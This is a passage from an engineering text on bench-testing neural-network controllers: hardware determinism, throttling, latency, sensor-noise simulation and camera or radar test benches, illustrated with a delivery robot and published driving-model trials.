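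Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran their small network on four Raspberry Pi boards with three generations of processor. With the runtime's default routines, the outputs were bit-for-bit identical on all four boards. Switching to a faster set of routines, XNNPACK, on the Pi 5 changed the 32-bit network's raw outputs on all 1,000 images, but not its predicted classes. The 8-bit network gave identical outputs in every combination of board and routines, because adding integers is exact in any order.

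That result does not hold on every chip. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, a common 8-bit instruction adds two products into a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. The sum 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, so the processor stores 32,767 instead. Newer x86 processors have an instruction that avoids the problem. A software-in-the-loop test on an older PC could therefore get sums in the robot's network wrong that the robot's ARM processor would get right.

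Neural processing units (NPUs), chips built to run neural networks, are less consistent still. *MLVC* (Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural video codec, a network that compresses video, built at Microsoft. It explains that some NPUs imitate 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit fractions, and that those with true 8-bit arithmetic still differ in how their compilers merge, order and round the calculations. Small errors can then build up until a quantised network's results vary more between devices than an unquantised one's. When the team used a leading earlier codec to compress a video on an Apple NPU and decompress it on an Intel one, the pictures were completely corrupted, even with the codec's quantised form.

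Video decoding is unusually fragile because both devices have to calculate exactly the same values and each frame builds on the last. A steering network that looks at one image at a time is much less fragile, because the next image shows the robot's error and the network can correct it. A network that carries a memory from one image to the next is more like video decoding.

A runtime can also use different routines from the ones the engineer selected. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested XNNPACK in one version of a runtime, which ran everything on its default routines without reporting an error. They found out only because they had logged which routines each run used. On a robot, a missing driver could similarly cause the network to run on the main processor instead of the accelerator. Its outputs would look normal, but it would run several times slower.

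An engineer can check all of this without a simulator. The engineer saves a few hundred camera images with the training machine's outputs for them, runs the same images on the target computer after every software change, and compares the steering angles. Comparing only the final decisions, such as "stop" or "go", would hide most differences. A reasonable rule for the delivery robot might allow a difference of half a degree on any image and require someone to look at every image that exceeds it. If many do, comparing the two machines layer by layer shows where the outputs first differ. The images should include dark, blurred and glaring ones, and the saved set should record the versions of the model, compiler and runtime. Michelson and colleagues' drone models, which changed about one answer in nine between a Mac and a robotics board, would have failed this check.

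### Heat and power limits

A chip turns nearly all its electrical power into heat. When it reaches its temperature limit it lowers its clock speed to cool down, which engineers call throttling, and the network slows with it. A simple formula describes how the chip warms up:

$$T(t) = T_{\text{air}} + P R \left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

$P$ is the power in watts, $R$ is how many degrees hotter the chip gets for each watt, and $\tau$ is the time constant, which sets how fast it warms. Suppose the delivery robot's computer draws 15 W. On an open bench at 25 °C, with $R$ = 3 °C per watt, the chip settles at 25 + 45 = 70 °C and never throttles. Under the robot's plastic lid, $R$ might be 5 °C per watt, and on a summer day the air might be at 35 °C. At 15 W, the chip would then settle at 35 + 75 = 110 °C. If its limit is 85 °C and $\tau$ is ten minutes, it reaches the limit after about 11 minutes.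 From then on, the computer can draw only (85 − 35) / 5 = 10 W.

The slowdown from a one-third cut in power is hard to calculate. If speed fell in proportion to power, a network that took 40 ms would take 60 ms. But chips usually lower their voltage along with their clock speed, so power falls faster than speed. If power followed the cube of the clock speed, the network would take only 46 ms. The robot has 50 ms per image, which lies between these two estimates, so the builders have to measure the slowdown.

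To test for throttling, the engineer runs the computer in its housing, at the power setting the product will use, with full-size images arriving at the full rate. The engineer logs temperature, clock speed and time per image until the temperature stops rising, which in this example takes more than half an hour. If the computer throttles, the time per image stays flat for ten minutes and then climbs or jumps as the clock speed drops. In the simulated drive, the robot would steer well at first and start to drop images in the twelfth minute. Two-minute scenarios with pauses between them would never reach that point. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra recorded 88 to 91 °C on their Pi 5 during sustained runs and noted that the heat made their timings vary but did not change the network's outputs.

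### Memory and competing programs

A network needs memory for its weights, the intermediate results of each layer and the images waiting to be processed. A network with 8 million weights needs 32 MB to store them as 32-bit numbers, or 8 MB as 8-bit numbers. Either amount is small for a single-board computer but far too large for most microcontrollers. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested their larger networks only on the Pi 5 and Pi 4 because the smaller boards lacked the memory or speed for ResNet50V2.

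A slow memory leak is harder to notice than running out of memory at start-up. If the robot's software fails to release 10 KB per image, it loses 0.2 MB a second and uses up 1 GB of free memory in 83 minutes. The operating system may then kill the network's process, or start moving data to the much slower storage card, so that some images take seconds. Testers can catch such a leak by logging peak memory use over a run at least as long as the robot's working day.

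Other programs compete with the network for the processor as well as for memory. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect on a full-size electric van that a computer can drive. Their procedure, TRIAGE, helps people who already own a vehicle find a publicly available driving model that can run on it. It checks whether the vehicle's cameras suit each model and whether the model answers in time, tries the remaining models on local recordings, ranks them by a public benchmark score, and tests any retrained model by letting it drive before release. The team ruled out one candidate without running it because it needed 70 GiB of memory and the van's graphics card had 48.

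The van's card was the same type as the one in their laboratory. They timed five models in the laboratory and then on the van in three conditions: with nothing else running, with the van's normal start-up programs, and with those programs minus three display tools and a camera process. The table shows each model's median time for one calculation, in milliseconds.

| Model | Laboratory | Van, model alone | Van, all programs | Van, display tools closed |
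|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 947 | 947 | 1,133 | 976 |
| ReCogDrive | 513 | 627 | 1,334 | 741 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 | 509 | 980 | 598 |
| WAM-Flow | 781 | 900 | 2,657 | 1,207 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 959 | 1,337 | 4,531 | 2,014 |

Even when run alone on the van, three of the five models were more than 10% slower than in the laboratory on the same type of card. With everything running, WAM-Flow took more than three times as long. Most of that slowdown came from display tools that let people watch the system and that a product might not need. A rig builder can underestimate a model's running time by testing without the robot's logging, mapping and radio programs, or overestimate it by running the rig's own graphs and recorders on the target computer instead of the workstation.

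### Inference time and end-to-end latency

The times in that table are inference times: how long the network itself takes. End-to-end latency runs from the capture of the image to the finished command, and includes everything before and after the network. For the delivery robot it might break down like this:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Camera exposes and reads out the image | 35 ms |
| Image travels to the computer and is unpacked | 40 ms |
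| Image waits for its turn | 45 ms |
| Software resizes the image | 10 ms |
| Network runs | 40 ms |
| Safety logic runs and sends the command | 30 ms |
| Total | 200 ms |

At 3 m/s, the robot travels 0.6 m in the 0.2 s before a new image can affect its steering or braking. Counting only the inference time would give an estimate of only 0.12 m. The robot needs another 0.75 m to brake at 6 m/s², so it has to detect an obstacle from at least 1.35 m away to stop in time. A high image rate does not guarantee low latency, because if the stages overlap, the robot can process 20 images a second and still act on images that are 0.2 s old.

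To measure end-to-end latency, the software records when each image was captured and subtracts that time from the time of the resulting command, using the same clock. On the complete robot, an engineer can check the result by switching on a lamp in front of the camera and using an oscilloscope to time the change in the motor signal. A rig that feeds in images downstream of the camera skips the first stage or two and may add delay, so its total can be too low or too high.

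On the van, the difference between the two measures determined which models could drive. The van's controller adjusts the steering every 10 ms, far faster than any of the models can run. Each model therefore plans a path for the next four seconds, and the controller follows the newest plan using the van's current position. Huang and colleagues required at least 95% of plans to be ready within 1.2 s of the newest image they used. They then timed six models on the parked van with its cameras and recording running. "Score" is the model's result out of 100 on the public benchmark, and times are in seconds.

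| Model | Score | Median inference time | Median end-to-end | 95th percentile end-to-end | Plans over 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.1 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1 of 5,617 |
| Latent-WAM | none | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0 of 2,870 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 7 of 310 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 1.204 | 38 of 562 |
| DriveVA | 91.2 | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.58 | 291 of 291 |
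| Alpamayo-1.5 | none | 1.62 | 1.97 | 2.10 | 326 of 326 |

Five of the six models meet the deadline on inference time, but only three meet it on end-to-end latency. The two that meet it only on inference time have the highest benchmark scores. ReCogDrive misses the deadline by 4 ms, and DriveVA misses it with every plan.

DriveVA's median delay while driving was 1.50 s. Straightening, compressing and handing over the image took 0.12 s, the network took 1.03 s, and decoding, further data preparation and publishing the plan took 0.34 s. Its software also took a new image only every half second, so each calculation had to wait for the next image and a new plan arrived every 1.5 s. The image behind the plan in use was therefore typically 2.26 s old. The network can matter much less, as it did in LTF. During hand-driven trips, LTF's inference took 0.06 s after the software had spent 0.63 s waiting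 for the last of three camera images, so a faster graphics card would barely have helped.

### The trips

The team then let the models drive along 143 m of access road with one right turn, with a safety driver ready to take over. The top speed was 4 m/s, a little faster than the delivery robot. LTF and Latent-WAM each completed all five trips. DriveVLA-W0, which TRIAGE had selected as the best-scoring model that passed the checks, completed four of five, enough to meet the acceptance rule the team had set. DriveVA and ReCogDrive each completed none of their five.

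This matches the latency check exactly, but it does not prove that latency caused the failures. Huang and colleagues point out that ReCogDrive's 4 ms can't explain five failed trips. In an earlier test at 1.5 m/s, DriveVA needed seven takeovers in 13.5 minutes. A reviewer who did not know which controller was running attributed four to bad plans, two to outside causes and only one to an out-of-date command.

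A test that changed only the delay gives better evidence. The team held back LTF's finished plans for an extra 0.5, 1 or 2 s. With an extra 0.5 s, LTF completed all three trips smoothly. With 1 s, it again completed all three, but the steering became jerky. With 2 s, both trips ended in a takeover after the van swung out of its lane. LTF completed the trips with 1 s of extra delay even though its plans were typically 2.34 s old, older than DriveVA's had been at the lower speed. DriveVA therefore probably failed at least partly because it planned badly on this road. Delay clearly can make a good model fail, but the limit on this van was above 1.2 s, and there were too few trips on too short a route to locate it exactly.

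The team also retrained LTF on 2,667 samples from local drives. On a recorded trip excluded from training, its average error against the human driver's path fell from 1.12 m to between 0.84 and 0.88 m. Two automatic checks, one for sensitivity to darker or compressed images and one for whether the model still used its images, raised no warning. On the road, the retrained model drifted steadily to the right on the straight section, and the safety driver took over after about 71 and 73 m on its two trips, whereas the original had completed every trip. The team withheld the retrained model. Its plans were as recent as the original's, so timing did not cause the drift. Neither an open-loop comparison nor a timing measurement would have caught the problem, but a closed-loop rig might have, if its simulated road was close enough to the real one.

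### Delay in simulators

Simulators can add delay to many more trips than a van can drive, as long as the simulated world keeps running while the model computes. All the results in this subsection come from simulation.

DriveWLA is a driving model that combines a language model with a network that predicts how the scene will change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic street scenes. At its faster setting, DriveWLA scored 38.39 out of 100 when the simulator paused during each calculation and 26.31 when the simulated world kept moving. At a slower, more accurate setting, the score fell from 41.47 to 29.40. The collision part of the score improved from 67 to 73 at the faster setting, but the share of the route that the car completed fell from 57% to 41%. A car that travels less far has fewer chances to hit something, so the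 better collision score doesn't show that delay made the car safer.

Each cycle took 1.61 s at the faster setting, on a data-centre graphics card more powerful than most vehicles carry. DriveWLA's own calculation took only 0.81 s of that. The rest was spent rendering and preparing images, much of which a real car would not have to do. The measured fall in score may therefore be larger than DriveWLA's calculation time would cause on that card, but smaller than it would cause on a car's slower computer.

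In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a driving model into a slow network and a fast one, which run on separate graphics cards. The slow network updates its prediction of the scene while the fast one makes each decision in about 110 ms. The researchers tested the model on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, and changed the delay directly by making each command take effect late.

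| Added delay | Driving score (out of 100) | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.30 | 56% |
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 52% |
| 500 ms | 50.24 | 17% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 | 1% |

The standard benchmark corresponds to the first row, and the second is closest to SWIFT's real speed.

SWIFT nearly stopped working at a delay that LTF tolerated on the van. The routes and speeds differed, but so did what each vehicle did while waiting for new output. SWIFT's simulated car repeated its previous command, while the van's controller kept correcting its course along the last plan. Huang and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their own simulations. When the SimLingo model had to answer within 500 ms and the car repeated the last command whenever the answer was late, the car collided on 80 to 90% of routes. When they froze the camera image for up to three seconds but kept giving the model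 fresh speed and position, collisions stayed close to normal. The delivery robot's network returns a steering command, not a path, so it is more vulnerable to delay.

The most useful experiment for the robot is to add delay on the rig in steps until the steering fails. If it fails at a total latency of 400 ms and the measured latency is 200 ms, the builders know they have a margin of 200 ms and can judge whether a hot day or a new logging program might use it up.

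### Which numbers to report

Average latency does not show how slow the slowest responses are, and these are the ones that cause accidents. A robot moving at 3 m/s whose latency alternates between 100 and 300 ms has an average latency of 200 ms, but it travels 0.9 m before responding to the slower images. This variation in latency is called jitter. The 95th percentile, the value that 95% of measurements stay below, is a better summary, but one command in twenty is still slower, or about one every second at 20 images a second. The report should therefore also give the highest latency measured and the length of the run, since longer runs tend to produce higher maximums.

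Suppose an hour's run of 72,000 images gives a median latency of 150 ms, a 95th percentile of 200 ms and a worst case of 620 ms. At 3 m/s, the robot travels 1.86 m in 620 ms. If the network reliably detects obstacles at 1.5 m and the robot needs 0.75 m to brake, the longest tolerable latency is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25 s. The robot meets this limit at the 95th percentile but not in the worst case. The builders can look for the cause of the 620 ms delay, but they also need a watchdog that brakes when 250 ms have passed since the last image that led to a command. They can test it safely on the rig. As Huang and colleagues advise, the deadline should be set before anyone measures the model, because builders may otherwise be tempted to extend it until their preferred model passes.

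"Full load" should mean the hardest conditions the product will meet, with all its programs running, the chip fully warmed up and the most demanding scenes. Some models take longer on some images than on others. Alpamayo-1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans, took a median of 4.5 s with all the van's programs running, and 7.5 s at the 95th percentile. Other models run more often in difficult places. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (Huang and Gao, 2026) describes a simulated Moon rover whose network estimates how far it can safely drive before it has to look again. This saves computing on open ground, but the network runs more often during the final approach, when the rover has to be most precise, so a timing test on open ground would miss the heavier load.

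### What the bench leaves out

Even with the real computer in its real housing, a rig on an indoor table can run cooler than a robot outdoors, where sunlight heats a dark lid, dust blocks vents, and a parked robot has no moving air to cool it. Builders can warm the room or use a heated cabinet, but they must guess how hot to make it until someone has recorded temperatures inside a robot outdoors.

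The power supply also differs, because a bench supply holds its voltage steady while a battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a large current. If the robot's 24 V battery has an internal resistance of 0.1 ohms and the motors draw 40 A to climb a kerb ramp, the voltage falls by 4 V to 20 V. A computer whose power converter needs 21 V would restart in the middle of the ramp. The rig would not reproduce this restart because its simulated motors draw no current.

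Vibration can loosen a camera cable or a memory card, so images arrive late, damaged or not at all. A bench test with a shaking table covers some of these faults, but few small teams have such a table. It is cheaper to leave the rig's logging in the robot's software, drive the robot over cobbles and kerbs for an hour on a hot day, and compare the latency, temperature and voltage with the bench run.

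## Feeding the sensors and reproducing their noise

Most timing tests work with any images of the right size, but a steering test needs images like those from the robot's own camera, including their flaws. How closely the rig's images match them depends first on the injection point, the place in the sensing chain where simulated data replace real data.

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in self-driving vehicles, describes how a camera image reaches the neural network. Light passes through the lens and a grid of colour filters, usually in the Bayer pattern, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue. The sensor chip turns the light into numbers, often one row of pixels after another (a rolling shutter), and sends them over a link to the computer. An image signal processor there fills in each pixel's two missing colours, adjusts the brightness, removes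 some noise and resizes the picture before the network receives it. Software also uses each finished image to set the sensor's exposure time and amplification (gain) for the next one.

### Four injection points

| Injection point | Code and electronics in use | Noise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of detected objects | Planning and safety logic | Modelled, as missed or misplaced objects | Lowest: a few messages over a cable |
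| Processed image | The above, plus the network and its runtime | Modelled | Low: a renderer and a graphics card |
| Raw data on the camera link | The above, plus the camera driver, the link and the image signal processor | Modelled at the sensor, then processed by the real electronics | Medium: a device that imitates the camera |
| Real stimulation of the sensor | Everything from the lens onwards | Real in the sensor, but the bench adds errors of its own | High: optics or moving machinery, and regular calibration |

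*Object lists.* *From Code to Road* (2026) tests a car's central computer by sending it only the information that a detector extracts from five camera images a second. The detector runs asynchronously with the simulator, as a camera on a real car would. Object lists suit planning software, but the delivery robot's network turns images directly into steering commands, so an object list would bypass the network and could test only the safety logic.

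Realistic detection errors are hard to write into an object list. Suppose a detector misses a person in 2% of images. If the rig drops people at random, independently in each image, the probability of missing the same person three times in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. A real detector may miss a person in a dark coat for a whole second, because the coat is just as dark in the next image.

*Processed images.* Most rigs for camera networks inject data at this stage because renderers already produce finished images. The robot's exposure control then has no effect on the images. When the delivery robot drives out of a dark underpass, a real camera may deliver overexposed images until its settings adjust. If that takes six images, the robot travels 0.9 m with little usable visual information. A renderer that always delivers well-exposed images doesn't reproduce this delay unless its builder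 makes it respond to the robot's exposure commands.

*Systematic Hardware Integration Testing for Smart Video-based Medical Device Prototypes* (Bause, Werner and Bringmann, 2025) describes a raw-data rig for a swallowable capsule that films the gut. The finished capsule will contain a small accelerator that selects which images to transmit. In the rig, an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, replaces the camera on the same two wires. Ordinary microcontrollers were too slow to imitate the camera, because they reach a clock speed of less than 2 MHz in software and the camera's clock runs at up to 75 MHz.

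The real camera takes 17 ms after the capture command to send its first usable pixel. The rig sent its first pixel within 6.5 ms and had the complete image on the FPGA in under 16.5 ms, so it could keep up with the camera. Bause and colleagues then deliberately delayed their image database's responses by up to 2.5 seconds, against a deadline of 120 ms. The FPGA flagged every late image. All but one of these images reached the prototype corrupted, and without the flag an engineer might have blamed the capsule for the corruption.

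The trial covered the capsule's image processing but not yet its neural network. The images came from patient recordings in PNG or JPEG format, which the workstation shrank and converted back to the Bayer pattern. Bause and colleagues expect these steps to lose little or no sensor data, but shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and JPEG compression smooths fine detail, so both probably remove some of the original noise. A raw-data rig can therefore send images in the correct format but with too little noise.

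### Photon noise and read noise

A camera pixel measures light by collecting the electrons that photons release. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one image to the next. This is photon noise, also known as shot noise. The circuits that read the pixel add an error of roughly constant size, the read noise $r$. Independent errors add as squares, so the noise as a share of the signal is

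$$\frac{\sigma}{N} = \frac{\sqrt{N + r^2}}{N}$$

Photon noise alone is 1% of the signal at 10,000 electrons and 10% at 100. With a read noise of 3 electrons added, the total is still 1% for a sunlit pavement that gives 10,000 electrons, 10.4% for a dim pavement that gives 100, and 44% for a dark coat that gives 10.

A rendered night scene has no sensor noise unless the builder adds it. Darkening a daylight photograph by scaling down its pixel values leaves too little noise. If the rig divides every pixel by 100, a pixel that varied by 100 electrons around 10,000 now varies by 1 around 100, so its noise is still 1% when it should be 10%. The correct method keeps each electron with a probability of 1%, which leaves about 100 electrons with a variation of about 10.

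Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, used this method to test a person detector in simulated low light. On real photographs, the detector's performance had seemed to depend hardly at all on light level, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in them averaged below 100 electrons per pixel. The team therefore took images of 500 well-lit people and darkened each in steps. The detector's score, which rewards finding people, avoiding false detections and drawing tight boxes, fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10. Below 3.5 electrons, it found nobody. The darkened images kept the original gain, so their pixel values were small as well as noisy, and the score might fall less with a camera that raises its gain at night.

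Pais and colleagues also compared artificially darkened images of people with real photographs of people taken in equally poor light, this time matching the gain. Images with the correct noise gave scores closer to the real ones than images that were only darkened, and on several measures only the scores from images with the correct noise were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. On the measures that require the tightest bounding boxes, the scores from both methods still differed from the real ones. The detector may respond to some remaining difference between the simulated and real images, or people may have labelled the dark photographs less exactly.

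### Measuring a camera's noise

Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, describe a way to measure sensor noise that needs only a white board and a dark box. The engineer photographs the evenly lit board in pairs at many exposure times. Subtracting one picture of a pair from the other removes the board and leaves the noise. Plotting the noise variance against average brightness gives a straight line, whose slope is the photon noise and whose intercept is the read noise. The engineer then takes ten pictures in complete darkness at each gain setting to capture read noise that a simple formula might miss.

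*Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) fits the same line to 100 identical shots and also corrects for the noise already present in an image recorded with another camera. The rig should add only the difference in variance between the two cameras, which works only when the robot's camera is the noisier one.

Manufacturers also publish noise profiles, but these are not always accurate. Bhatt and Kaiser tested synthetic noise by comparing how well a noise-removal network cleaned it up with how well it cleaned up real noise. The gap was 54–64% smaller with their calibrated models than with the manufacturers' profiles. For two Sony cameras, Adobe's profiles were close to their own measurements. The iPhone they calibrated smoothed plain surfaces even in its raw files, so calibrating with the white board underestimated its noise, and they had to correct the model with pictures of textured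 scenes. The delivery robot's builders should check whether their camera also smooths its raw files.

Simulated noise belongs in the raw data, before the image signal processor. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) points out that many earlier methods added it to the finished picture, where real noise has a different form. A typical brightness curve (an exponent of 1/2.2) multiplies a small variation by 5.6 at 1% of full brightness, but by only 0.66 at 50%. The step that fills in missing colours also spreads each pixel's error to its neighbours, which turns fine speckle into blotches. A rig that injects processed images has to reproduce these steps on the workstation, and its version may differ from the chip's.

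Some disturbances are not random from pixel to pixel. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) lists banding, which appears as stripes, and rounding errors from converting the signal to whole numbers. External interference can also cause stripes. Some lamps on a 50 Hz supply flicker 100 times a second, so a rolling shutter that takes 20 ms to read the image records two bright and two dark bands. A network trained on lane edges might follow such a band, and adding random pixel noise would not test for that.

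### Motion sensors, lidar and radar

A gyroscope measures turning rate, and the robot adds up its readings to get a heading, so errors accumulate. If the gyroscope reads 0.01° per second too high, the heading is 0.6° off after a minute, and at 3 m/s the estimated position is about 0.9 m to one side. Random noise accumulates more slowly, with the square root of time, so an error of 0.02° after one second grows to only 0.15° after sixty. A rig that adds random noise but no constant error will make the robot's navigation look much more accurate than it is.

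*PASS* (2026), a simulator for aircraft landings, has a fuller error model, with a constant error, random noise, a slowly wandering error, a scale error (1% would make a 90° turn read as 90.9°) and axes that are not quite perpendicular. It generates both the motion-sensor data and the rendered view from a single trajectory. If the two came from slightly different trajectories, software that combines them would fail on the rig because of a mismatch that does not exist on the real machine.

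The physical alternative is a turntable, which rotates a real sensor at a known rate while the rig runs. The sensor's errors are then real, but a turntable cannot reproduce a long acceleration or the vibration from cobbles. *TinyCVIO* (2026), on navigation for a tiny drone, describes a cheaper method. A person moves a 3D-printed holder by hand, carrying a motion sensor and the same type of camera as the drone, while motion-capture cameras track it. A data logger aligns the recordings to within a millisecond. Hand movements lack propeller vibration, and replaying the recordings is an open-loop test. Other rigs model the sensors completely. The one in *Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform* (2025) has a real reaction wheel, the spinning disc that turns a satellite, but computes the gyroscope readings and adds noise to them, so its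 results are evidence about the wheel.

A lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and simulated lidars often omit the intensity (strength) of each returning pulse and the distortion caused by movement during a sweep. *MVSim-SLAM-Bench* (2026) provides no intensity because its simulated worlds have no data on materials, so a network that recognises road markings by their reflections could not run on it. The benchmark does reproduce the sensor's rotation in one version of each recording. A sweep takes 0.1 seconds, during which the delivery robot would move 30 cm, and a simulator that measures every point at one instant leaves out the effect of that movement.

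The number of points also matters. A lidar like the benchmark's main one, with 32 rings over 45° and 1,024 columns per turn, puts about 20 points on a child one metre tall and 30 cm wide at 10 m, but only about 5 at 20 m. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) uses point density over distance to check a simulated lidar. To reproduce sensor faults, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers 27 routines that damage lidar data, ten of them environmental. One repeats the last good sweep, and another delivers sweeps several frames late.

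On a radar bench, an echo generator receives the radar's signal, delays it, shifts its frequency and sends it back. A delay of 200 nanoseconds imitates an object 30 m away, and for a 77 GHz radar, raising the frequency by about 1,540 Hz imitates one approaching at 3 m/s. The radio waves are real, as are the radar's antennas, electronics and noise. Direction is harder to imitate, because the echo comes from wherever the generator's antenna stands. Engineers can move the antenna or combine several, and *Multi-Target Flexible Angular Emulation for ISAC Base Station Testing* (2025) and *Multi-feed Plane Wave Generator for Compact OTA Multi-Target Emulation* (2026) both develop ways to control the angle of several simulated targets at once.

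A simulated echo can be placed perfectly and still be too simple. The medium-range radar in *KAN-powered large-target detection for automotive radar* (2025) separates objects 0.35 m apart in distance, so a 4 m car covers about eleven distance steps. A bench that returns one echo per car therefore gives the radar software a much simpler target than a real car would. The only noise in that paper's simulated data is white noise, without the interference that other radars would add on a street full of cars.

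### RETINA: a screen in front of the lens

Benches for testing cameras usually show the rendered scene on a screen. Panicucci, Ornati and Topputo (2024), in *RETINA*, describe one for spacecraft cameras at the Politecnico di Milano. A closed black box holds a small OLED screen, two groups of lenses and the camera. One lens group enlarges the picture to fill the camera's view, and the other makes the light rays parallel, like light from a very distant object. Moving the lens groups adapts the bench to cameras with fields of view between 4° and 22°.

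A bench's lenses add blur that the camera would not have in orbit. In optical calculations, an early two-lens design spread each point of light over a radius of 47 to 299 micrometres on the camera's chip, where pixels are usually a few micrometres wide. The final design uses five lenses and has a blur radius of 5 to 18 micrometres.

The lenses also distort the picture and are never perfectly aligned. Panicucci and colleagues displayed patterns of dots, compared the direction the camera recorded for each dot with the intended one, and fitted a formula to the differences. The software uses this formula to distort each new picture the opposite way before displaying it. With this correction, new dots appeared within 30 arcseconds of the right direction, or 1.5 mm at 10 m (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The remaining error is about the size of a screen pixel.

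For stars, the team got below that limit by lighting three neighbouring pixels. If a pixel gets 60% of the light, its right-hand neighbour 30% and the one above it 10%, the centre of the light lies 0.3 pixels to the right and 0.1 up. This brought 99% of the dots within 8 arcseconds. The method works only for points, because in an image of a kerb or a face the neighbouring pixels already show other parts of the picture.

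The bench's average error also shifted over 28 hours as the temperature changed, while the spread of the errors stayed constant. Panicucci and colleagues left the shift uncorrected, arguing that hardware tests are supposed to include such effects. That is reasonable for judging whether software copes with a small misalignment, but the drift comes from the bench's lenses, so a test with tight tolerances needs a fresh calibration.

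The navigation software worked out the camera's orientation in 972 of 1,000 star images, in line with software-only simulation. Finding the Moon's edge in more than 4,000 images went slightly worse than in simulation, mainly because a screen pixel looked larger to the camera than one of its own pixels. Panicucci and colleagues warn that a bench in this state tests whether the hardware and software work together, not how accurate the algorithm is.

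### What a screen still distorts

RETINA's published tests cover where the light falls but leave brightness calibration to other work. Brightness calibration matters more for a night test, because the camera's noise, though real, will have the right size only if the screen sends the camera as much light as the real street would. The builder therefore has to measure how many electrons the camera collects at each screen setting.

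A screen's range of brightness is limited too. After calibration, the smartphone OLED in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) had 124 evenly spaced brightness levels per pixel, while the capsule camera's 10-bit pixels distinguish 1,024. If the brightest level stands for a sunlit wall, a person in shadow at 0.4% of that brightness falls halfway between black and the first level, so the screen shows them as either black or too bright. No screen can match the brightness of low sun shining into the lens.

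Screens refresh at their own rate, so a picture that arrives just after a refresh waits 16.7 ms on a 60 Hz screen. The rig adds this delay, which is equivalent to 5 cm of travel at 3 m/s. A short exposure can also capture half of one picture and half of the next. *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (2026) solves a similar problem by wiring the display's refresh signal to the camera's trigger, and checks the total delay with a 2,000-frame-per-second camera.

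Parallel rays make everything appear equally far away. That is right for stars, but on such a bench a leaf 10 cm from the robot's lens would look as sharp as the house behind it. A street robot's camera also usually needs a much wider view than RETINA's 22°, so a bench for it would need new optics.

### Rendered images against real ones

In *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying*, Ahmed, Bates and colleagues (2025) measured how much real sensors change a result. They simulated one satellite approaching another and ran each part of the approach twice, once with modelled sensors and once with real ones on benches at Stanford.

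At long range, a camera pointed at a screen gave navigation errors broadly similar to those from rendered images. The team used only the central 500 × 800 pixels, about a sixth of the image, where the bench was best calibrated.

At close range, a physical model of the target replaced the screen. One robot arm held the model and another held the camera, with a lamp for the Sun and ten light boxes for the glow of the Earth. A neural network located landmarks on the target. The mean position error was 0.046 m with rendered images and 0.125 m with the real camera. The rendered test was too easy, because the network had trained on synthetic images and the real ones had less contrast between the target's parts and the background. But the physical test was in one respect harder than space, because the software that blacked out the laboratory left a visible patch beside the target, which caused some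 of the error.

The effect was subtler in satellite navigation. When the team fed generated radio signals into real receivers, the mean error was 8.4 mm, against 8.7 mm with modelled receivers. But with real receivers the errors took longer to settle at the start, and the satellite made larger corrections, which used 25% more of its manoeuvring capacity. Comparing only average accuracy would have missed these differences.

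These are single runs, so the exact ratios mean little. The simulation also paused until each camera image arrived, and the team left a representative flight computer for future work. The benches therefore give evidence about images and signals but not about timing.

### Images reconstructed from real drives

A virtual street modelled by hand takes time to build and tends to look too tidy. Software can instead reconstruct a street from recordings of a real drive. In Gaussian splatting, a common method, the software represents the scene as very many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered pictures match the recorded ones. The rig can then move a virtual camera through the scene. According to *Apollo World* (2026), recent methods render camera images and lidar data from the same blobs, which keeps the two sensors consistent. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues,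 2026) applies neural reconstruction to closed-loop driving tests.

*Instant NuRec* (2026) tests whether a fast reconstruction, made in a single network pass, can replace one optimised separately for each scene. Five versions of driving models drove through both kinds of reconstruction in 20-second runs, six per scene, with everything else unchanged. The five ranked in the same order in both. This supports using the fast method to choose between models, but it doesn't show that either reconstruction matches the real road. The ranking can be correct even if every model scores too high.

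*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) applies the same design to images that a generative model produces as the car drives. It keeps the traffic, physics and starting positions fixed, changes only the source of the images, and repeats this with several types of driving model. The delivery robot's builders could run the same experiment. If the robot stays on the pavement with rendered images but leaves it with reconstructed ones, its success depends on the image source, and the builders need to find out which set is closer to what the robot's cameras record on a real street.

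Reconstructed scenes have two weaknesses as rig input. They are most reliable near the recorded path. If the robot drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the software has to fill in views that no camera recorded, and this drift is the kind of behaviour the test needs to examine. Fitting one scene to many images also averages out much of their noise, so a reconstructed night street needs noise added, as other rendered images do.

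### Choosing the injection point and checking the noise

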